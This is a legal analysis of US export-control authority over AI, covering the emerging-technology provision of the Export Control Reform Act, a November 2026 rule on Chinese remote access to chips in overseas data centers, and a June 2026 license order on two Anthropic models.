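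A control on a named product may also do little to stop an ability from spreading. If three companies sell models that can write working attack code, restricting one leaves foreign customers with two others. Four members of Congress from both parties raised this in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking whether other public models had the same ability as Anthropic's and whether Commerce had tested all of them against the same standard.

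The government could reasonably reply that a new technology may exist at only one company, and that this may be the best time to control it. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognized in its toxins proposal that one company may already be using a technology while others are still developing it. Congress also allowed interim controls by notice to "a person", so it expected some controls to begin with one company.

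But BIS could notify a single company without defining the technology as that company's product. It could identify the technology as models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, then notify the only company that has one. If a competitor later released a similar model, BIS could notify the competitor too. That approach would fit section 4817 much better than a list of product names.

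The general powers are more flexible here. BIS can describe an item in the 0Y521 table by "model number" or by a broader term that need not be specific to a company. BIS created the 0Y521 system before the Act, and Congress left it in force in 2018. Mayer Brown suggests using it to publish technical thresholds for worrying AI models, which would give every developer the same information.

### Does identification have to come first?

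The power to impose interim controls seems to depend on identification under subsection (a). Under section 4817(b)(1), the Secretary controls technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and interim controls are one way of doing so. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, summarizes the provision as allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That summary omits the identification requirement, which decides whether the provision reaches trained models.

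The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to read the provision this way. In its 2018 notice, BIS wrote that the Act authorizes controls, "including interim controls", once a technology "has been identified". BIS (2022) again described the section as covering technologies that the Secretary identifies through the statutory process.

The best argument for the government is that an interim control would be nearly useless if BIS had to finish a long public process first. A foreign customer could copy a weights file in a day, and a notice asking for comments would alert the customer to do so before the control took effect. Congress also did not say when the comment period must take place, so the agencies could meet in secret, identify a technology, send a letter the same day and ask for comments later.

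That argument works fairly well for comments but not for identification. Interim controls still have a purpose if identification comes first, because BIS may need months to write a rule and the Wassenaar Arrangement may need years to adopt one. The agencies can also meet quickly in an emergency, since nothing in subsection (a) requires them to take months to decide.

In 2018, BIS asked for comments on whether AI included any specific technologies that it should control, and it expected to propose new entries later. The government might also argue that this request satisfied the process, but BIS had not identified AI as a whole, let alone models that did not yet exist.

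In the June 2026 letter from Representative Liccardo's office, the four members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process. They cited the paragraph on levels of control, but the process is in subsection (a)(2). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered the interagency part of the question at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order had no interagency review and that none was required. He said BIS does not necessarily follow the same interagency process for is-informed letters as for licenses.

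Kessler may be right about letters that rely on the Regulations' end-use rules. Section 4813 of the U.S. Code still directs the Secretary to act "in consultation with" State, Defense and Energy, but consultation does not require their approval. His answer does not work for section 4817, because Commerce could not properly use that section's interim controls unless the agencies had identified the models through their joint process.

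### Does the section add any power?

Section 4817 can be read as mainly obliging BIS to use powers it already has. Its heading begins "Requirements to identify and control" these technologies, and its text says the Secretary "shall" establish controls. Section 4813 already lets BIS list items, require licenses and notify exporters individually. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* offers some support for this reading, because it describes how Commerce has fairly regularly used is-informed letters for chips and chipmaking equipment on legal grounds other than section 4817.

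BIS has nevertheless written more than once that section 4817 "authorizes" controls. Subsection (b)(1) does help the government. Its example of an interim control supports BIS's broad view of is-informed letters, and it covers the reexports and in-country transfers that section 4813(a)(15) leaves out. If the agencies had identified a model and a copy of its weights was on a server in Singapore, BIS would have a firmer basis for a notice about moving that copy to Indonesia.

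So section 4817 probably gives BIS a little more power while imposing many duties on it. It is harder to say whether BIS can avoid those duties by citing section 4813 instead. A developer could argue that the government should not use general language to get around the detailed procedure Congress wrote for emerging technologies. Courts often apply a specific provision over a general one when the two conflict.

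These two provisions don't clearly conflict. Congress told the Secretary to control whatever the process identifies, but it did not forbid controls on anything else. If it had, a company could keep BIS from acting quickly on almost any new product by claiming that the product was an emerging technology. Section 4817(g) preserves other export control powers, but it seems to concern powers under other laws, so it adds little here.

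BIS can therefore probably control a trained model under its general powers even if it has not followed section 4817. Developers and the public would then lose the comment period that Congress promised for new technologies. BIS has already done this once with AI, in the satellite-image rule.

### What the choice means for foreign investors

Congress tied section 4817 to investment law because a foreign company can obtain a technology by buying into its developer. In section 4811(10) of the U.S. Code, it described export controls as a "critical element" of the policies behind foreign investment law. An emerging technology that BIS controls under section 4817 automatically becomes a critical technology for CFIUS, as the law firm Covington's *Commerce Requests Comment on Criteria for Identifying Emerging Technologies* (2018) explains.

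This lets CFIUS review a minority stake in the developer if the investor gets a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. The parties generally must notify CFIUS at least 30 days before closing if the developer would need a license to export the technology to the investor. Some investors from close allies are exempt.

Suppose a fund in Abu Dhabi buys 2 percent of an AI developer and gets the right to send an observer to board meetings. If BIS has required a license under section 4817 to send the developer's model to any country, the fund generally must notify CFIUS, even if it never asks for a copy of the model. If BIS requires a license only for countries under a U.S. embargo, the fund probably doesn't have to, although CFIUS can still review the deal.

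BIS can affect investment in the same way without section 4817 by adding an entry to the Commerce Control List for regional stability reasons. It did this for advanced chips and, until November 2026, for some model weights. JD Supra notes that companies could look for the words "emerging technologies" in the list to learn whether they might have to file.

The choice of section matters more when BIS acts by letter. A letter that relies only on an end-use rule does not make an unlisted model a critical technology, but a valid interim control under section 4817 does. Because these letters are private, an investor may have to ask the developer whether one exists. If Commerce sent the letter without first identifying the technology, the control might be invalid, and the investor would also have to decide whether to file anyway.

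## Whether remote use of computing power is an export

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips can often rent them in another country. For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated such rentals as outside its rules. In November 2026, it began requiring licenses for chips that go into data centers with large Chinese customers. BIS based this requirement on the chips' end use and did not classify the rental itself as an export.

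### What counts as an export or a release

Section 4801 defines "export" as either the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner" or the release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Congress defined reexports in much the same way, for items that go from one foreign country to another. It did not define "release", so exporters rely on BIS's definition, which requires a foreign person to learn technology or source code.

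Renting a chip does not fit either meaning. Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 100 H100s in a Malaysian data center. It sends data and instructions to the chips and receives the results. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the company learns nothing about how Nvidia designed them.

Some transfers made during the rental can still be exports or reexports. The data center might send controlled software for managing the chips to the customer. The customer might also train a model and download the weights to Shanghai, and that download could require a license if the weights are an item under the Act and subject to the Regulations.

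The rules on deemed exports make it even harder to call the rental an export. They cover only technology and source code, so a Chinese engineer in a Texas office can run programs on an H100 without anyone exporting the chip. An engineer who uses the same chip from Shanghai has less contact with it than the one in Texas.

BIS's best textual argument would be that Congress wrote that export "includes" these two meanings, which suggests that the list is incomplete. But in both meanings, an item or information about it reaches someone new. The words "in any manner" describe how an item leaves the country, but it must still leave. BIS could also try to call computing power an item in its own right, but computing power is what a chip does. Similarly, a Malaysian factory that uses an American machine tool to make parts for a Chinese customer has not sent the machine to China.

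### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

BIS reached a similar conclusion in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's questions about how the Regulations apply to its business.

In January 2009, a provider of cloud and grid computing asked whether it needed licenses to sell computing capacity to foreign customers. (Grid computing links many computers to work on one task.) BIS answered that the service was not subject to the Regulations, because the provider was not sending the customer a commodity, software or technology. BIS added that sending customers software for using the service could be an export, and that Americans still could not knowingly support certain weapons programs. It also concluded that the customer, not the provider, was the exporter of any controlled data that the customer created and sent abroad.

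The January 2011 opinion considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export if its foreign administrators working in the United States could see controlled technology that customers had stored on its servers. BIS decided that it does not, because the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data. Customers still had to protect their own technology.

In November 2014, BIS concluded that a company was not exporting software when foreign customers used it on the company's servers without downloading it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) treats the opinion as reaffirming the 2009 position. According to Wiley, BIS's view depended on the customers receiving no code, software license key or controlled technology. The same reasoning matters for AI models that run on their developer's servers.

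Cloud companies relied heavily on these opinions. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the companies built their compliance systems on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. A provider had to obey Treasury's sanctions and the limits on helping weapons programs, but it generally didn't need a BIS license to rent out a chip it could not have shipped to the same customer. The law firm Freshfields described the law the same way while Congress was considering a bill to change it.

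BIS can change its advisory opinions, but they are useful evidence of what the Act means because BIS had held its view for nine years when Congress passed the Act in 2018. Congress also used a definition of export very close to the one BIS had adopted in 2016. If Congress had wanted the Act to cover cloud computing, it would probably have changed that wording.

### Early attempts to control access indirectly

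By 2025, BIS was looking for ways to restrict remote access without abandoning these opinions. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, notes that the AI Diffusion Rule was partly meant to limit China's access to computing power in offshore data centers.

The AI Diffusion Rule also let BIS reach cloud providers that already had chips in the United States. Training a model for a customer on those chips was only a service, but BIS presumed that some of this training would end in an unlicensed export of model weights covered by 4E091.

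The legal structure of this approach was sound, because a company can break the law by knowingly helping someone else make an illegal export. But the approach worked only if weights were an item under the Act. It also did not cover customers who rented chips to run an existing model or to train one below the threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS lost this limited control when it deleted 4E091 in November 2026.

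On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement closer to its later approach. BIS warned sellers that they might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for companies from China or another D:5 country. It also warned that a provider's use of chips it already owned for such training could count as an in-country transfer. Both warnings applied only if the trained model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

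In January 2026, BIS added another indirect control by making customer screening one of the conditions for some chip sales to China, according to the Federal Register.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would give BIS direct authority over remote access by adding it to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require licenses for remote access and penalize violations.

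The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a bill printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item from somewhere other than the item's location. The item must be subject to American jurisdiction, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that its use could seriously endanger American security or foreign policy. The definition covers careless as well as deliberate access, but the bill would not lower the intent required for a criminal conviction.

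This power covers software as well as chips, and foreign persons from any country. The text that the House debated has no list of countries or uses, so the Secretary could require a license for a French company's use of chips in Virginia after finding a serious enough risk. In the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described a narrower power. He said the definition applied to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and he gave examples such as training models to help make weapons of mass destruction.

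The bill would also add remote access to section 4813(a)(15), the main basis for is-informed letters, so BIS could tell a single cloud company by letter that it needs a license to serve certain customers. The bill does not amend section 4817, on emerging technologies. BIS would have to inform congressional committees about planned remote-access rules, including their likely effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval.

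The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. Neither bill has become law, and both will expire if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

#### Does the bill prove that BIS lacks the power?

Opponents of BIS's November 2026 rule can cite the bill's supporters. Representative Michael Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" under current law. Baumgartner said the bill would let Commerce require a license when a Chinese company wants to rent advanced chips in an overseas data center. Ten months later, BIS addressed almost exactly that situation without the bill.

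The government can reply that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, similarly refers to a gap that many people "perceive" in BIS's authority.

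Courts would probably give the bill little weight. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court warned against using later, unsuccessful proposals to interpret an earlier law. What House members believed in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Opponents might cite *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Court relied partly on Congress's later actions to hold that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. But there Congress had passed several tobacco laws while the agency was denying that it had the power, whereas here only the House has acted.

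The Act's definitions and BIS's opinions are better evidence, and they show fairly clearly that remote access alone is not an export. That doesn't settle whether BIS can restrict the sale of chips because of who will use them remotely.

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS put its new control in section 744.24 of the Regulations. A company needs a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies access to a significant volume of computing power. The control also covers access by companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is located elsewhere.

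The control covers chips and computers under 3A090 and 4A090, along with related software and technology, but not separate high-bandwidth memory. It also covers indirect access, so a data center can't avoid it by selling computing power through a reseller in Singapore. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on BIS's usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. A server assembled in Thailand is still covered if it contains a covered American chip.

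BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese subsidiary wants to buy the same chips abroad. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in an online store or posts on a social network.

#### The threshold

BIS counts computing power as significant if it exceeds 12 million in aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s.

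| Chips available to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s | 9.5 million | No |
| 757 H100s | 11.98 million | No |
| 758 H100s | 12.001 million | Yes |
| 334 B200s | 12.02 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked data centers | 12.67 million | Yes |

This is a small cluster by the standards of AI developers. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used for model weights in 2025. The limit makes more sense as a control on running models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fits on about 16 H100s, so 757 of them could run about 47 copies. In the preamble, BIS mentions both training and running advanced models as concerns.

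TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how much computing they do over time. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a day would put a data center over the limit. One that rents 700 for a year would not, even though it could do more than 300 times as much computing.

BIS also adds together the computing power of "linked data centers." According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they operate as one. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

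The preamble is less clear about how to count unrelated customers. BIS refers in one part to computing power for "an entity" from China and in another to computing power for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in one building, the first wording could leave both below the limit, while the second suggests adding their chips together. Morrison Foerster's summary also adds up access across the whole data center. BIS could clarify this in a final rule.

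#### Changes after delivery

A data center might have no Chinese customers when it buys its chips but take some on later. If it starts providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold amount of computing power, section 744.24 requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to have a license. This applies even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

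A data center therefore has to keep track of who owns its customers. BIS expects data centers and chip sellers to perform "robust due diligence", including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control. The exemption for recommender systems may also require them to know something about how customers use the chips, since a company can use the same chips to recommend videos and to train a chatbot.

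### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners or customers bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for a data center in the state of Johor. BIS was not enforcing its worldwide license requirement at the time.

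1. In December 2026, the company rents 600 of the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent, but the aggregate TPP is 9.5 million. The company doesn't need a license under section 744.24.
2. In March 2027, the tenant asks for 200 more chips. That would bring the total to 12.67 million, so the Malaysian company needs a license before it provides them. The chips have been in the same building for two years.
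3. The company considers providing the extra 200 chips from its data center in Indonesia. If the two data centers are linked, BIS counts all 800 chips together, and the company still needs a license.
4. The company then orders 1,000 B200s to expand in Johor. The seller needs a license whoever the tenants are, because of the new requirement for chips sent to Malaysia. If the seller knows that the new chips will serve the Chinese tenant above the threshold, it also needs a license under section 744.24.

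If the data center in Johor were American-owned, its supplier could avoid the license for Malaysia by reporting the sale. But BIS did not extend that exclusion to the end-use control, so the data center would still need a license to provide a Chinese tenant with more than 12 million TPP.

If all the chips were in Virginia, section 744.24 would not apply, because the data center could buy them from an American seller and the Chinese tenant could use them remotely without any export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. BIS has therefore restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in Malaysia more tightly than their use of the same chips in the United States. The House bill would let BIS close that gap.

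### How much of the rule the Act supports

The license requirement for new shipments has the strongest basis. Section 4813(a)(5) lets the Secretary require licenses for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and shipping an H100 to Malaysia is plainly one of these. BIS could require a license for every H100 that goes there, so it can presumably limit the requirement to those that will serve Chinese companies.

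BIS can control a sale because of what the buyer will later do, even if that activity isn't an export. For example, designing a missile is not an export, but BIS can require a license to sell a computer to someone who will use it to design one. Opponents can argue that BIS is doing indirectly what it can't do directly, but end-use controls usually work this way.

The Act's separate power to list dangerous end uses supports section 744.24 less clearly, because Congress tied that power to weapons proliferation and a few similar threats. BIS mentions some of these threats, including more effective weapons and cyberattacks, but the section applies equally to a Shanghai hospital chain and an arms maker. BIS can reply that it often can't tell what a remote customer will do, and that case-by-case review lets it approve the hospital chain. It can also rely on its general licensing power, which doesn't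 require a listed end use.

#### Is a new tenant an in-country transfer?

The provision on changes after delivery depends on the definition of an in-country transfer, which is a change in an item's "end-use or end user" within the same foreign country. BIS could argue that a new Chinese tenant changes either one.

It is hard to call the tenant a new end user. In the Regulations, BIS describes an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, but a remote tenant uses the chips without receiving them. If the tenant is in Shanghai, the change of user also doesn't happen entirely "within the same foreign country". The Malaysian company still owns and runs the chips and decides who can use them.

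BIS has a better argument that the end use has changed, since the chips remain in Malaysia but now do different work. Switching from processing Malaysian bank records to training a Chinese company's model is a change of use in the ordinary sense. The change is less obvious when both the old and new customers train language models. If a change of customer is always a change of end use, a cloud company could make thousands of in-country transfers a day. BIS avoids that result with a threshold, but the threshold comes from the rule, not the Act.

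A court would probably accept this reading for a data center that rents a large block of chips to one Chinese company for a long period. Otherwise, a chip buyer could avoid the control on new shipments by waiting until after delivery to sign Chinese tenants. The reading is weaker for small additions. If a Chinese company already rents 750 H100s and adds eight, the data center passes the threshold, but the use of the other 750 has not changed. The reading is weakest when a Chinese company buys a Singaporean tenant, because the same people may keep running the same programs on the same chips, with only the tenant's ownership changed.

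BIS may also have trouble getting a court to respect its expertise on these questions. After *Loper Bright*, courts can still give weight to an agency's careful and consistent reading of a statute. But BIS took a different view of cloud computing for 17 years, and it said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Act lets the President direct export controls, so the unusual authorship doesn't make the rule invalid.

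### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

Some data centers were already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, which is 90 days after November 19, 2026. The deadline is tight because applying by that date is not enough, and BIS and the other departments can take up to 90 days to decide an application.

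This part of section 744.24 has the least support in the Act. A tenant that has rented the same chips for the same purpose since 2025 has not caused an export, a reexport or a change in end use. Congress did not give BIS a general power to license the continued use of goods abroad. BIS could rely on section 4813(a)(16), which allows other necessary actions, but a court may doubt that this catch-all lets BIS require licenses for an activity that Congress left out of the paragraph on licenses.

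BIS seems to have chosen its words with this problem in mind. It warns that data centers without a license will "face future export restrictions", not that they will violate the Regulations by continuing. BIS can lawfully carry out much of that threat, for instance by refusing to license a data center's next order of chips, or by adding the operator to the Entity List if the operator meets the criteria. The Act supports the provision much better if it is read mainly as a warning about future sales.

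#### The dispute over past deployments

In the rule, BIS also commented on the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these comments "significant but contestable". They matter because a company that broke the rules in 2024 or 2025 could face penalties even if it gets a license now.

The argument that earlier projects needed a license would probably depend on the word "for". In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that sellers need a license when chips are "for entities headquartered in" China, and that this requirement dates from November 2023. BIS could argue that chips in a data center built to serve a Chinese tenant were for that tenant. It calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which could suggest that the old and new requirements are closely related.

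But if the 2023 requirement had already covered remote tenants, BIS would have had little need to extend it with section 744.24. Wiley states that before the new rule, American export controls did not stop data centers from providing this kind of access. Amo told the House in January 2026 that there were no "clear or consistent safeguards" against it.

The May 2026 guidance adds to the uncertainty because BIS gave permission to keep using chips only to "bona fide operators" of data centers. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) applies this permission to data centers that may have received chips without a required license. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. A data center that relied on the guidance can't be sure BIS would consider it one.

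A company accused of a past violation would have good defenses in most cases. The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency can't make rules retroactive unless Congress clearly allows it. BIS could say it is only interpreting the existing rule, but courts are wary of new interpretations that create large penalties for past conduct. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of its overtime rules, partly because drug companies had followed their own understanding for decades without objection. Cloud companies have a stronger argument, since BIS had told them in writing that selling computing power was not subject to the Regulations.

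These defenses would not protect every arrangement. Suppose a Chinese company paid for the chips, chose a newly formed Malaysian firm to hold them and had the sole right to use and resell them. The Chinese company would be the real buyer, and BIS could treat the seller's 2024 shipment as one "for" a Chinese entity without relying on remote access.

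## The June 2026 license order for two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Customers used both models over a network and never received the weights. The order went further than the chip rule of November 2026, under which BIS licensed the chips but did not treat remote use as an export. Commerce lifted the requirement after eighteen days but did not concede that it had lacked the power to impose it.

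### The letters

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn.

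Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June 12 order, an is-informed letter that bound only Anthropic. He required a license to export, reexport or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. He expressly included deemed exports, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement was to last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

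Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would end up using the models. He apparently did not explain why that risk was unacceptable. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) of a lack of detail.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans in the United States, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic understood that officials were reacting to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the workaround narrow and thought it gave an attacker nothing more useful than other public models did. It called the order a misunderstanding and said the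 government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide it to the organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved, all American. Only a bank on the list could let a French analyst in its New York office use Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the requirement for Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

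On June 30, he withdrew the June 12 controls entirely, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds. By then, Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's filters and promised the government more access to future models. It restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

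### The emerging-technology ground

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on an emerging technology once the President's interagency process has identified it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, testified in July that the order did not go through interagency review and did not need to.

In that testimony, Kessler may have been describing only how BIS issues letters, and the agencies could have already identified a class of models, such as those able to find and exploit software flaws. They had time, since the government was testing Fable 5 in the weeks before its release. But when Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he did not cite such a decision. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office elsewhere in the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global (2026).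 The center's tests could give the agencies evidence that a model is dangerous, but they can't replace a decision that Congress assigned to a process including State, Defense and Energy.

The order is also hard to reconcile with some of the section's other conditions. The section required Lutnick to consider the countries and end users involved, yet he imposed the same requirement for Canada as for China. Congress did not forbid that, but a letter that made no distinctions is poor evidence that he considered them.

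When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he made no exception for China, although section 4817 generally requires a license to send an identified technology there. He could have relied on the waiver for finished items that a company generally offers its customers. That waiver would fit Fable 5 fairly well but Mythos 5 poorly, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved organizations. A simpler explanation is that the agencies had never identified either model under section 4817.

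The order may also conflict with the exemption for informational materials. The U.S. Code expressly applies that exemption to section 4817, although the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable treats it as a limit on the President's emergency powers that the export rules lack. The exemption matters more for a model's answers than for its weights, because an answer is often ordinary text of the kind Congress meant to protect. Commerce could reply that the exemption covers only material that already exists, as Treasury's sanctions rules have long provided, and that a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. An Anthropic customer has raised the exemption in a lawsuit.

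The exemption and the country factors are open to argument. The missing identification is a more basic defect, because without it the Secretary has nothing to control under section 4817(b)(1).

### The military-intelligence ground

Lutnick's other authority was section 744.22(b) of the Regulations, which doesn't depend on any interagency process. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)" of any item subject to the Regulations, if BIS finds an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists those countries as Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in groups E:1 and E:2, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

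BIS defined both terms narrowly:

- **A military-intelligence end user** is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard. Russia's GRU qualifies. China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, does not, although another section of the Regulations covers such agencies.
- **A military-intelligence end use** involves developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed military items, or incorporating something into them, in support of such an organization.

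BIS needs to satisfy only one of the two definitions. Using a model to break into a foreign ministry's network may not meet the second, because it need not involve any listed military item, but a risk that the GRU would use the model meets the first. Mayer Brown, which is otherwise critical of the order, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk.

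#### Can it cover every foreign person?

The government's best argument starts with the word "diversion". Diverted items usually go to an apparently harmless buyer first, so BIS must be able to require licenses for sales outside the named countries. Suppose BIS learns that a software reseller in Singapore is sharing its account with Chinese military intelligence. It could tell Anthropic to get a license before dealing with that reseller, and perhaps with similar resellers nearby.

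The government could extend this reasoning to everyone. A hosted model is easy to divert, since a user in Beijing needs only a borrowed password, and Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities. On this view, the GRU could gain access through any foreign account.

The wording of section 744.22 makes that hard to accept. BIS may require a license for "specific" exports, but a requirement that covers every destination and every foreign person is specific only about the product. An applicant must also give BIS all the information it has about the military-intelligence end use or end user, and a company applying to serve a Canadian hospital would have none to give. BIS would still have reviewed that application under a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a suspected GRU front but not for an ordinary customer.

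An unverified account creates the same risk of diversion when an American holds it. Lutnick didn't restrict Americans in the United States, presumably because the Act does not let him require a license for purely domestic use. That is a good reason to leave them out, but their exclusion weakens the claim that the order tracked the risk of diversion, because the order covered a Norwegian researcher on Anthropic's staff, whose identity the company knew, but not an anonymous American customer.

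Semafor reports that officials had at least one narrower concern, about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Section 744.22(b) could support a license requirement for such a partner if BIS had evidence linking the partner to Chinese military intelligence.

Such a letter would also match BIS's usual practice. Just Security explains that is-informed letters normally cover dealings with particular parties, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS used military-intelligence concerns to require a license for every foreign person. The section therefore probably supports a license requirement for the named countries and for intermediaries that show some sign of risk, but not a worldwide one.

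#### A ground that Lutnick did not use

BIS had a better rule for stopping Anthropic from serving a foreign spy agency. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, a 2021 rule, restricted what Americans may do in connection with military-intelligence end uses and end users, even when no item is subject to the Regulations. Section 4812 directly supports that control because it covers Americans' activities for foreign military and intelligence services.

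Under this rule, BIS could treat the hosting itself as the regulated activity, without having to prove that a model is an item or that using it is an export. If BIS suspected that a customer in Shanghai was working for Chinese military intelligence, it could tell Anthropic that continuing to serve that customer required a license. The rule would not have supported the order Lutnick wanted, because it requires a connection to a military intelligence agency, and most of Anthropic's foreign customers have none.

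### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both of Lutnick's grounds apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, including deemed exports. If a customer's use of Fable 5 is none of these, Anthropic could serve foreign customers without a license even if both grounds were otherwise sound.

In the central sentence of his June 12 letter, Lutnick required a license for the export or transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models", without mentioning access. He cited the Regulations' ordinary definitions. Anthropic could therefore have argued that it had to stop sending the weights abroad but could keep letting foreign customers use the models. Testing that argument would have been dangerous, because Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties. He clearly meant the order to cover use as well, since he wrote in his June 26 letter that he was permitting trusted partners "to access"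 Mythos 5.

The answer depends on what the foreign person receives:

| Transaction | What the foreign person receives | Does it fit the Act and the Regulations? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Japan | The weights, or the means to run them | An export, if weights are an item |
| A Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco works with the weights | The weights | A deemed export, if weights are technology |
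| A customer in Paris asks a hosted model to edit a letter | Edited text | Not an export of the model |
| A French student in Boston asks it to explain a theorem | An explanation | Not a deemed export of the model |
| A customer in Paris gets unpublished instructions for making a controlled missile part | Technology | Possibly an export of the instructions, but not of the model |

Export controls are hard to apply to customers abroad because the model doesn't move when they use it. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, describes what crosses the border as access to capability "rather than possession of technology" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of them sent a copy of the weights to Ireland, that transfer would be an export, but there wouldn't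 be another export each time someone in Dublin asked the model a question.

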